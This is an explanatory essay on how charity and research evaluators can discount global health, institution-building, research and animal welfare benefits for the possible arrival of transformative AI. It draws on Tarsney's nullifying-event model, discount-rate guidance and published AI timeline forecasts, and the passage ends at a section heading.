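# Discounting global health, institution-building and research for the possible arrival of transformative AI

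## What the calculation does and the ideas behind it

Charities, governments and research funders often pay for work whose benefits arrive over decades. Better schooling can raise a child's earnings throughout their working life, and a research grant may lead to a vaccine twenty years later. A discount for transformative AI lowers the estimated value of such spending to allow for the chance that very powerful AI arrives before some of the benefits do and makes them irrelevant.

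Suppose a programme raises a family's income by $100 a year for 40 years, or $4,000 in total. There is a 50% chance that within 15 years transformative AI makes the extra money irrelevant, either because the family has become far richer anyway or because a catastrophe has left nobody alive to spend it. The gains in the first few years are very likely to matter, but those in year 35 probably won't. If the yearly risk stays constant, the expected benefit is about $1,820, or 46% of the original figure. A programme that paid out the same $4,000 within two years would keep about 96% of its value. The two programmes looked equally good before the adjustment, but after it the faster one is worth about twice as much. The adjustment matters to a donor choosing between programmes because it reduces their value by different fractions.

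### The terms, with a small example

"Transformative" is used here in the strict sense of Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser, also on its staff, reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Consultants already use the word for AI that reorganises a business. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that even cheap mass surveillance, which might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, falls far short of Karnofsky's standard. The strict sense matters because AI that only speeds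 up office work would barely reduce the value of extra income to a poor farmer.

The calculation starts with a benefit stream, a list of a programme's benefits by the year in which they occur. It also requires the chance of a nullifying event, after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether the programme took place. The hazard rate is the chance that this event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The survival curve shows the chance, for each year, that the event has not happened by then.

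Suppose a programme pays $100 at the end of each of three years, and the hazard rate is 20% a year.

| Year | Benefit | Chance of no nullifying event so far | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 80% | $80 |
| 2 | $100 | 64% | $64 |
| 3 | $100 | 51% | $51 |
| Total | $300 | | $195 |

The programme keeps $195 of its $300 undiscounted benefit, so its persistence factor, the share that remains, is 65%. The survival column runs 80, 64, 51 rather than 80, 60, 40 because each year's risk applies only to the probability remaining from the year before.

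In the 40-year case, if the hazard is constant, a 50% chance of transformative AI within 15 years implies a hazard of about 4.5% a year. The chance that it has not yet arrived is then 50% at year 15, 25% at year 30 and 16% at year 40. But the programme's value depends on the whole curve, and a median date fixes only one point on it. If the 50% is instead spread evenly over the first 15 years, with no chance of arrival afterwards, the programme keeps 59% of its value, compared with 46% under the constant hazard.

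### Tarsney's nullifying events

The idea of a nullifying event comes from the debate over longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. One objection is that nobody can predict such effects. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model to test how much this objection weakens the case for longtermism.

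Tarsney considers someone who tries to put the world into a better state, S, in the hope that it will stay there when it would otherwise have stayed out. S might be a constitution that protects some right, or simply the survival of civilisation. The value of the attempt depends on four conditions:

- **Importance:** S is significantly better than its absence.
- **Tractability:** the attempt can significantly raise the probability of S.
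- **Persistence:** once the world is in S, it tends to stay there.
- **Complement persistence:** without the attempt, the world would have tended to stay out of S.

The last condition, complement persistence, is easy to overlook. Suppose a funder pays for a new vaccine. Its persistence is high, since the vaccine is unlikely to be lost once invented. But its complement persistence may be low: if another laboratory would have produced the same vaccine six years later, the funder has added only six years of protection, however long doctors go on using it.

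Each of the last two conditions fails through a different sort of event, and either event stops the original effort from making a difference. A negative nullifying event puts the world outside S, and a positive one puts it into S, whatever anyone did earlier. In Tarsney's main example, S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation in the part of the universe we could reach. A self-destructive war would be a negative event, and the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth after our extinction would be a positive one.

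AI might design in a week the vaccine a grant is meant to develop, or it might cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody to vaccinate. The grant loses its later benefits in both cases. An optimist and a pessimist about AI can therefore apply much the same discount to the grant, provided they agree on when AI will have such large effects.

The link with discounting is a piece of probability theory. Let *r* be the expected number of nullifying events per year. If *r* is constant, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is *e*^(−*rt*). In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, the "steady state" model, the expected value of the attempt is

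EV = *p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is the amount by which the attempt raises the probability of S at the start, *v* is the yearly value of being in S, and *T* is the time after which nothing can depend on the choice any more. Economists use the same expression, *e*^(−*rt*), to shrink future benefits at a constant rate *r*. Here the shrinkage comes entirely from the chance that the benefit will have stopped depending on the attempt, and nobody has to care less about the future to accept it.

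When *T* is very long, the integral is close to 1/*r*. A hazard of 1% a year therefore gives the equivalent of 100 years of benefit, even if S could in principle last for millions of years. A hazard of 10% a year gives the equivalent of ten years, and by Tarsney's figures 99% of the value then falls within the first 46 years.

Tarsney used the model to compare $1 million spent on reducing risks to civilisation (the longtermist option) with $1 million spent on public health in poor countries. The health option buys 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to one year in full health. With deliberately cautious values for everything else, the longtermist option wins in the steady state model only if *r* is below about 1.2 in a hundred million per year. In Tarsney's other model, humanity settles other stars, so the stakes grow with the cube of time and the threshold is higher,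 at 1.35 in ten thousand. Uncertainty about these inputs favours the longtermist option, though perhaps only because of tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, which Tarsney finds uncomfortable.

Tarsney treats *r* as constant largely for simplicity. If someone is unsure whether the true rate is high or low, each uneventful year is evidence that it is low, so the effective rate falls over time. The rate also varies by cause. Tarsney suspects that it is higher for institutional reforms than for efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if today's reformers fail. This matters to funders of institution-building even if they have no interest in AI.

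### From the far future to the next few decades

Applying this method to AI and ordinary charity changes several things, starting with the time horizon. Tarsney's calculation starts 1,000 years from now, far enough ahead that only broad trends are predictable. A programme that raises incomes or trains civil servants has nearly all its effects within decades, and none of them grow with the cube of time, so the steady state model is the relevant one.

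This calculation also takes its hazard rate from a different source than Tarsney's does. Tarsney found little evidence to constrain *r* and so reported results across a huge range. The value of the longtermist option in the space-settlement model changes by more than 17 orders of magnitude between a rate of one in a hundred and one in a hundred million. For AI there are published forecasts, and although they disagree by decades, the result varies much less. Moving the median arrival date from 5 years away to 40, again at constant hazard, raises the persistence factor of the 40-year income programme from 18% to 72%. That fourfold difference could change a funding decision, but it is small enough that the calculation is still worth doing.

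Tarsney's comparison uses global health as a fixed benchmark, with a value taken from outside the model. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use antimalarial bednets in the same way, at about $4,000 per life saved. This is reasonable for their purpose, and Tarsney notes that an error of one or two orders of magnitude in the benchmark would hardly affect the main conclusions. But a factor of two may decide a donor's choice between bednets and a schooling programme, so the value of global health has to be calculated in the same way as that of the other options.

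Greaves and MacAskill also discuss the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected differences between our possible actions fade with time, perhaps so quickly that near-term effects dominate. They accept this for some decisions but reject it for the largest ones facing society. Their counterexamples are states of the world that would last extremely long once entered, such as a future controlled by an artificial superintelligence that could copy itself indefinitely and watch for any challenge. If they are right, efforts to influence which of these states we enter could matter for a very long time. The benefits of an ordinary development programme, however, may wash out all at once when such a state begins.

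Tarsney requires nullifying events to be independent of the choice being evaluated, which may not always hold when the event is the arrival of transformative AI. Giving cash to villagers almost certainly does not change when transformative AI arrives. But a grant for computer science, or for a regulator that will one day oversee AI companies, might change both the date and what follows, and a survival curve does not include that part of the grant's value.

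### Three reasons to discount

Ordinary discount rates already reduce the value of later benefits, for several reasons. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), part of the guidance for appraising British public spending, sets a standard rate of 3.5% a year after inflation, made up of three parts. Pure time preference, the wish to have a benefit sooner simply because it is sooner, accounts for 0.5 percentage points. Another 2.0 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less. The remaining 1.0 point covers catastrophic risk, an allowance for unpredictable disruptions that appraisals normally leave out. The AI discount belongs with this last part because it concerns whether a benefit will still make a difference.

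The Treasury discounts effects on health at 1.5%, leaving out the part of the rate that accounts for growing wealth. Greaves explains why in *Discounting future health*. A sack of rice adds far more to the well-being of a starving family than to that of a well-fed one, but health economists construct the QALY so that each unit adds roughly the same amount of well-being. Greaves also rejects pure time preference for health, but accepts uncertainty as a good reason to discount, along with the practical advantages of having healthy people earlier, such as the work they can do.

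The clearest precedent for treating a possible upheaval as a discount rate is the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change. As Greaves describes it, Stern discounted future well-being by 0.1% a year without holding that later people matter less. The rate was an estimate of the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct for reasons unrelated to climate change, in which case money spent on the climate would bring no benefit. In Tarsney's terms, such an extinction is a negative nullifying event. A benefit due in a century keeps 90% of its value at 0.1% a year, but only 1% at the 4.5% used in the income example. The charity evaluator GiveWell also includes an allowance for upheavals in its discount rate.

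Greaves gives a positive counterpart from medicine. Simple models of a health programme assume that doctors will treat future cases of a disease just as they do today. Treatments improve, so such models tend to overstate the harm that prevention avoids. But medical progress cannot bring back someone who has already died, so, human extinction aside, uncertainty is a reason to discount a death only up to the date it occurs. Common practice is instead to discount each lost year of life according to when the person would have lived it. At 5% a year, that shrinks a loss of 60 healthy years from a death today to 19.

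The AI discount can overlap with the ordinary rate in two places, the first of which is wealth. If AI makes the family in the income programme rich, its extra $100 loses value for the same reason that the Treasury's 2.0% is meant to capture. The overlap is probably small, because that figure assumes growth of 2% a year, far less than a new industrial revolution would bring. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned as independent advice, proposes cutting the growth assumption to 1.5%.

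Catastrophic risk is harder to handle. Freeman and Groom point out that the current guidance combines unspecified amounts of existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in its 1.0% allowance for this risk. At the Treasury's 3.5% rate, $100 of extra income in year 30 is worth about $36 today, and a 25% chance that the income survives AI's arrival reduces that to $9. If the whole 1.0% duplicated the AI hazard, the evaluator should remove it first, which would raise the answer to $12. The right figure is between $9 and $12. Freeman and Groom recommend taking obsolescence out of the rate and allowing for it in the estimated benefits. A persistence factor does this for AI by weighting each year's benefits and leaving the discount rate unchanged.

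Greaves considers explicit modelling of this kind more accurate in principle than a general discount rate, but sees practical merit in the rate because it saves labour and stops analysts from treating the same uncertainty differently. The arrival date of transformative AI is the same for every programme, so evaluators can share one survival curve. But the share of a benefit that AI's arrival would end differs between programmes, such as bednets and court reform, and a general rate handles that variation badly.

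## Decide which benefits the arrival of transformative AI would end

To find out how much of a benefit AI would end, an evaluator can ask whether having run the programme would still make a difference to the beneficiaries' situation after transformative AI arrives. If not, AI's arrival is a nullifying event for that benefit, and only the years before it count. Otherwise, the benefit continues, and an AI discount would undervalue it.

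Suppose a charity digs a well, and ten years later AI-driven growth brings piped water to every village in the region. Even if the well still works, its benefit has ended, because the villagers would now have clean water without it.

Transformative AI could end some of a programme's benefits but not others. Bednets prevent deaths, and children who avoid malaria may also earn more as adults. AI could make the extra earnings irrelevant without reducing the value of the lives saved, so the evaluator should assess the two benefits separately.

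### What could follow the arrival

Which benefits would end depends on which of three outcomes AI brings about. In a catastrophe, AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people. Under widely shared abundance, the beneficiaries become far richer and healthier within a few years. If change is slow or unequal, AI transforms the richest countries while poor people elsewhere see little improvement for decades or even lose ground.

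In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. Rapid progress here means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as any AI-related event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. That includes disasters that most people would survive and excludes a loss of control without mass deaths, so the figures are only a rough guide to the probability of the catastrophe branch. Anyone who accepts them should still put most of the probability on the other two branches, where benefits fare very differently.

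### Five benefits

Human extinction would immediately end all five benefits below. Nobody would be left to live longer, earn more, use the courts or take the medicine, and without farmers there would be no caged hens for a welfare law to protect. The cases differ only if people survive and keep some control over their lives.

When a bednet saves a two-year-old from malaria, the benefit lasts whether transformative AI brings abundance or change comes slowly. Without the net, the child would have died, and no later technology would reverse that.

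Abundance may even increase the value of saving a life. In *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, Oscar Delaney (OscarD, 2022) argued that the charity evaluator's discount rate gives too little weight to AI. A commenter, MichaelStJules, replied that a saved life might become more valuable if AI improves or lengthens the lives of the people whom the charities save. On this view, only the risk of extinction or global catastrophe should count against life-saving work. Delaney accepted the point and wondered whether the best guess for the life expectancy of someone alive today should be over 100 years, perhaps far more.

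The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median expert forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. That gain is smaller than the one Delaney had in mind and may not extend to countries with malaria, but it supports the same conclusion. An optimist and a pessimist about AI can agree on the discount for a vaccine grant but not for a saved life, because the pessimist should reduce the estimated benefit of saving a life and the optimist should leave it unchanged or increase it.

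The one exception is that the programme has to prevent the death before AI would have prevented it anyway. MichaelStJules thought this would rarely matter for GiveWell's recommendations, which mostly bring benefits within a couple of years of a donation. It matters more for a policy like a tobacco tax, because many of the deaths it prevents would have come decades later. In the same survey, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but only 500,000 if it is rapid. A programme that starts preventing those deaths in 2050 would have less than a third as many to prevent if progress is rapid.

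Deworming programs give children cheap tablets that kill parasitic worms, and much of the hoped-for benefit is higher earnings when they grow up. A child who takes the tablets at eight might work from eighteen to sixty, so transformative AI could disrupt the income gain at any point in the next five decades.

Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a family with twice the income. If abundance raises a family's income from $1,000 a year to $20,000, an extra $100 would add only a twentieth as much to the family's well-being as it did before, so most of the benefit would be gone.

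However, deworming may raise earning power by a percentage. If someone earns 5% more because of it, they will still earn 5% more if all wages rise twentyfold, and on the same assumption that gain is worth as much as before. The result therefore depends on where the new income comes from. If AI makes workers more productive, the gains from deworming could add to those from AI. If machines do the work and families live on transfers or very cheap goods, a 5% advantage in the labour market adds almost nothing.

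If change is slow or unequal, the family stays poor and every extra dollar still matters. But even then, the gain from better health can shrink if AI takes the jobs in which a healthier worker would have earned more.

A funder might help a low-income country build a competent tax authority and an independent audit office. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), AI can help administer taxes and detect fraud where institutions already work reasonably well, but it can't supply the political will to tax powerful people. If that is right, AI may raise the value of a sound tax authority that already exists when the software arrives.

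AI could also help a government destroy the reform. Rethink Priorities points out that cheap surveillance makes it easier to suppress dissent than to provide good public services. Rulers have historically had to make concessions to workers because they needed a productive workforce, and automation weakens that pressure. If a regime uses AI to entrench itself and then closes the audit office, this is a negative nullifying event, because the office is gone regardless of who paid for it.

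This risk extends beyond poor countries. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. New institutions in poorer countries are probably more fragile than those democracies.

Under shared abundance, AI might give any willing government an excellent tax service, which would end the benefit of having built one earlier. An evaluator who knows the country's politics could reasonably conclude that nearly all of the benefit would last, or hardly any.

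Suppose a research grant today leads to a promising drug molecule in 2034. The grant's benefit is only having the molecule sooner than AI would have found it, and there is no benefit if AI would have found it before 2034. AI could reduce or eliminate the benefit under slow change as well as under abundance, because it would only need to be in use in laboratories, not in villages.

AI threatens the value of some kinds of research more than others. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that AI may make it much easier to find a promising molecule but does little to shorten the work of proving that a medicine helps patients at a safe dose. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that clinical trials will take about a year as AI gets better at designing drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied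 that a lack of intelligence is rarely the largest barrier to progress. If Teslo is right, AI would reduce the value of paying for a trial less than the value of paying for the search for a molecule.

AI will probably duplicate research on cancer sooner than research on sleeping sickness. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but attract less than 1% of research spending. It expects AI drug discovery to keep favouring diseases with profitable markets unless someone changes the incentives.

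An animal welfare law, such as a ban on cages for hens, may stop producing benefits once transformative AI arrives. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* recommends counting almost no benefits after that point unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. It gives the example of McDonald's, which may not keep its promise to buy cage-free eggs, or even exist, once AI has remade the economy. When the review applied a rough AI discount to an evaluation of a Polish animal charity, the median time that corporate commitments stay relevant fell from 37 years to nine.

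One reader objected that people in a radically different world might still want cheap, familiar food, so McDonald's would have no obvious reason to drop its pledge. The reply was that nobody should assume the pledge would keep its value. That seems fair, but it is a better reason to discount the pledge heavily than to treat it as worthless.

Laws may last longer than pledges. The review suggests that parts of US law are unusually likely to carry over into a transformed world. According to a more sceptical forum post, *the future will be weirder than that*, there is no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to still have any force after AI reaches human level. Even if the law lasts, its benefit ends if meat and eggs made without animals drive the farms out of business.

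### How long the change takes to reach people

The diffusion lag is the time between an AI milestone and its effects reaching the people a programme serves. MichaelStJules also raised this in reply to OscarD, arguing that if AI doesn't cause extinction, it could still take years to affect the poorest countries much, so a discount based on the date of arrival would be too steep. Delaney agreed that this weakened the post's conclusion, which had assumed that the world would move quickly to either collapse or economic growth of at least 20% a year.

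Another commenter, RobertM, thought the lag would hardly affect the discount rate unless one defined transformative AI differently or was very pessimistic about how solvable certain scientific problems are.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects on the world, so a forecast of when it will arrive already includes some of the lag between AI becoming capable and those effects occurring. A forecast of when AI will be able to perform a list of tasks includes none of that lag. To avoid counting the same delay twice, the evaluator should add only the years between the milestone in the forecast and the change in the beneficiaries' lives.

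The point about science is weaker, because many of the obstacles in poor countries aren't scientific. In the forum discussion *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, one participant argued that the Industrial Revolution had probably done more to lift people out of poverty than any known health programme. Another agreed about the overall effect but replied that it had taken a considerable time, and asked when AI would change beneficiaries' lives enough to undermine a programme's expected benefits.

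To assess how AI could help poor countries, Rethink Priorities considers three explanations of why countries stay poor: geography, institutions and trade. AI looks most helpful with geographic problems such as tropical disease, heat and poor soil. It could speed up drug discovery, help breed hardier crops and improve weather forecasts. But a country needs skills, infrastructure and working institutions to use new technology, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. For example, a better diagnostic test does little good in a clinic that lacks staff or medicine.

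Trade could make matters worse. Countries such as South Korea grew rich by moving workers from farms into export factories. Rethink Priorities warns that automation in rich countries could remove the advantage of low wages before most poor countries have done the same. AI also threatens call centres and basic coding, which some economists had hoped would provide an alternative. The World Bank also worries that developing economies could fall further behind if they adopt little AI, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*.

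Kudymowa's *What does AI progress mean for health systems* expects that, over the next few years, AI will help most where clinics lack information or coordination, and least where they lack staff, buildings or political support. AI may also move a bottleneck without removing it. If software finds more people with tuberculosis than local clinics can treat, patients will wait for treatment instead of diagnosis.

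Expert forecasts also suggest a long lag between rapid AI progress and abundance in developing economies. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected these economies to be growing at close to 6% a year in 2050 even after rapid AI progress, compared with 4.4% in 2025. An economy that grew at 6% for 25 years would be about 46% larger than one that grew at 4.4%. If a family's income rose in line with that, an extra $100 would be worth about two-thirds as much to them as it would have been without the faster growth.

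These sources may be too cautious about the most powerful AI. Rethink Priorities deliberately excludes superintelligence, the case in which the constraints it describes are most likely to stop applying. An AI that could build and run clinics would not need much absorptive capacity from anyone else. The surveyed experts also gave a one-in-ten chance that developing economies would be growing by at least 11% a year in 2050. An evaluator would do well to try both a lag of a few years, to represent abundance, and a lag of several decades.

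The lag also depends on the benefit. It may be close to zero for a molecule, because drug companies will use AI as soon as it works. It is probably short for a farm law in a rich country. It is longest for the deworming gain, especially if the worker lives in a village with poor roads and no reliable electricity.

### Investments that gain value

Some investments could be worth more after transformative AI arrives. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a June 2026 call for proposals worth $10–30 million, gives several examples. It outlines four possibilities, which could overlap, and leaves catastrophic risks to another of the funder's programmes.

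In one medical scenario, AI produces many decades of progress in a few years, and the main obstacles become approving treatments and getting them to poor people. In another, AI speeds up research done on computers but has much less effect on laboratory work, trials and manufacturing. The economic scenarios differ more widely. Explosive growth might make it technically possible to end global poverty, with no guarantee that poor people would receive a share. Or AI might take over the factory and office work through which poor countries hoped to develop, and shrink the wages that their governments tax.

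Clinical trial sites in poorer countries and regulators who can assess new drugs quickly would be valuable in both medical futures. Tax systems that rely less on wages would help if AI displaces workers. Coefficient Giving also mentions absorptive capacity, the constraint Rethink Priorities emphasises. The surviving share of the benefit from investments like these can exceed 100%.

The call lists examples of what might be worth funding but does not estimate how much good the funding would do. Trial sites and regulators also take years to build, so they gain this extra value only if they are ready when the new treatments appear. If AI eventually makes ordinary trials unnecessary, the sites will lose value again.

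### Programmes that affect AI or its spread

The survival curve relies on Tarsney's condition that nullifying events are exogenous, meaning independent of the funder's choice. Even a war in which a civilisation destroys itself qualifies, because the events needn't come from outside society. One can check the condition by asking whether a well-informed forecaster of transformative AI would have reason to change the forecast on learning that the programme has gone ahead. If not, the condition holds.

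Distributing bednets, or reforming the courts in a small country with no AI industry, is very unlikely to affect when transformative AI arrives or what happens afterwards. Training officials who regulate AI companies could affect both, because those officials may decide whether an AI system is released and who can use it. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market.

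Those effects could be much larger than the programme's ordinary benefits. With eight billion people alive, a programme that lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many with bednets would cost $32 million, at the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill used. The effects could also be harmful, since a clumsy restriction might delay useful medicines without making anyone safer. Either way, the evaluator has to estimate them separately.

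A milder version of the problem applies to the drug regulators and trial sites on Coefficient Giving's list. They won't affect when AI arrives, but they could shorten the lag before the medicines it helps develop reach patients. In the experts' forecasts for 2050, rapid AI progress prevents about 1.1 million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. If better regulation brought that improvement forward by one year for 1% of those who would benefit, it would save about 11,000 lives. The evaluator should add such a gain directly, because a survival curve with a fixed lag doesn't account for changes in the lag.

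### Filling in the table

Many benefits will shrink but not disappear after AI arrives. The surviving share is the fraction of a year's benefit that still depends on the programme once AI's effects have reached the beneficiaries. Suppose a programme would produce $100 of benefit in some future year without those effects, there is a 50% chance that they will have arrived by then, and the surviving share is 20%. The expected benefit is $60, of which $50 comes from the case in which the effects haven't arrived and $10 from the case in which they have.

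The entries below are starting points for the five cases, meant to be replaced with numbers for a particular programme. The surviving shares apply if there is no catastrophe. If a catastrophe kills everyone, they are all zero.

| Benefit | Branch that ends it | Diffusion lag | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's life saved in the next two years | Catastrophe | Not needed, unless AI would have prevented the death | 100%, or more if AI lengthens lives |
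| Income gain from deworming | Catastrophe; abundance, if income no longer comes from wages | A few years under abundance, decades under slow change | Near zero under abundance; most of it under slow change, unless AI takes the jobs |
| Stronger public institution | Catastrophe; either other branch, if rulers dismantle it or AI provides the same service | Depends on the country's politics | Anything from zero to more than 100% |
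| Research finding | All three, once AI would have made the same finding | Near zero for a molecule, longer for a trial result | Near zero |
| Animal welfare law | Catastrophe; abundance, if farming ends or the law loses its force | Short in a rich country | Low, without a specific reason to expect the law to last |
| *Another benefit* | | | |

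## Turn published AI forecasts into a survival curve

An evaluator who knows which benefits AI would end, and how long its effects would take to reach people, still needs dates. Forecasters rarely publish the chance, year by year, that AI has made a deworming programme irrelevant. Plenty of them publish dates for AI milestones, though, and two or three such dates are enough to build a survival curve:

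1. Choose a milestone as close as possible to the event that would end the benefit.
2. Find at least two dated probabilities for that milestone from one source, such as 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035.
3. Fill in the years between those dates, either with a constant hazard or by fitting a smooth curve.
4. Adjust for any condition the forecaster attached, and for the chance that the milestone never arrives.
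5. Work out the hazard for each year and the share of probability that survives it.
6. Move the whole curve later by the diffusion lag.

The arithmetic takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. Choosing the milestone is harder, and it can change the answer more than any other step.

### Choose the milestone

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation and do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to set aside roles such as jury service, where being human is part of the job. The combined forecasts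 gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so those dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People also answered the occupations question after estimating when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction.

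The survival curves differ just as much. The tasks forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies a hazard of just under 3% a year. The occupations forecast gives 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which implies about 0.7%. If those rates held, the chance that the milestone hadn't arrived 40 years after the survey would be 31% under the tasks wording and 74% under the occupations wording.

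Even the answer format affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for several fixed years, while the other half gave years for several fixed probabilities. The median for the tasks milestone was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because they could not tell which was more accurate.

Rose Hadshar reports a similar gap among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In a survey that followed a 2022 tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or would bring an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance that "transformative AI", defined in the survey as world output rising at least 15% above its previous annual record, would arrive by the same year. Both figures are badly out of date, but the ratio between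 them is still useful. Many of these forecasters evidently thought that AI could become able to do nearly everything without making the economy grow that fast.

For deworming, the growth milestone is the better choice. Growth of 15% a year is close to what would make a small income gain irrelevant, so the evaluator would need to add only the time that growth takes to reach the villages. But the growth milestone leaves out catastrophe, since output would not jump if AI killed everyone, and the evaluator would have to add that risk separately. For a grant to find a drug molecule, a capability milestone fits better, because AI could duplicate that work as soon as it matched good chemists and the growth milestone would come far too late.

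Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they discuss AI timelines. They range from the development of a system with particular capabilities, through effects on the physical world, to the death of everyone. For a programme that builds public institutions, the closest to a nullifying event is probably the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Mowshowitz thinks this could realistically happen in 2027 but probably won't, which isn't precise enough for a curve. An evaluator usually has to use a less suitable milestone that has better numerical forecasts and correct for the difference.

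### What forecasters currently expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of its expert panel. In April and May 2026, the panel estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half its members will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

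The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those dates may well be too late. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

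The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to advance much sooner. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the top AI developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Their preferred method estimates how much AI already speeds up programmers and extrapolates the trend. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident, and his own forecasts were 60% and 80%.

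Within three months the group had moved its forecasts much earlier. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) before 2028, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

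Other people published forecasts in the same month. Mowshowitz puts a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower change, and summarises Erdil's forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel himself predicts that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, but he gives no probability, so nobody can build a curve from his forecast.

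| Source | Milestone | Forecast | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, August (Halstead's figures) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
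| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | No slowing down |
| Erdil, as reported by Patel | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None |
| Erdil, as reported by Patel | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | None |

Only the first two rows give more than one date for the same event. The November forecast for TED-AI is newer than the August forecast for an automated coder, and TED-AI is closer to being a nullifying event, but the forecast gives a single date, which fixes only one point on the survival curve.

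### From two dates to a yearly hazard

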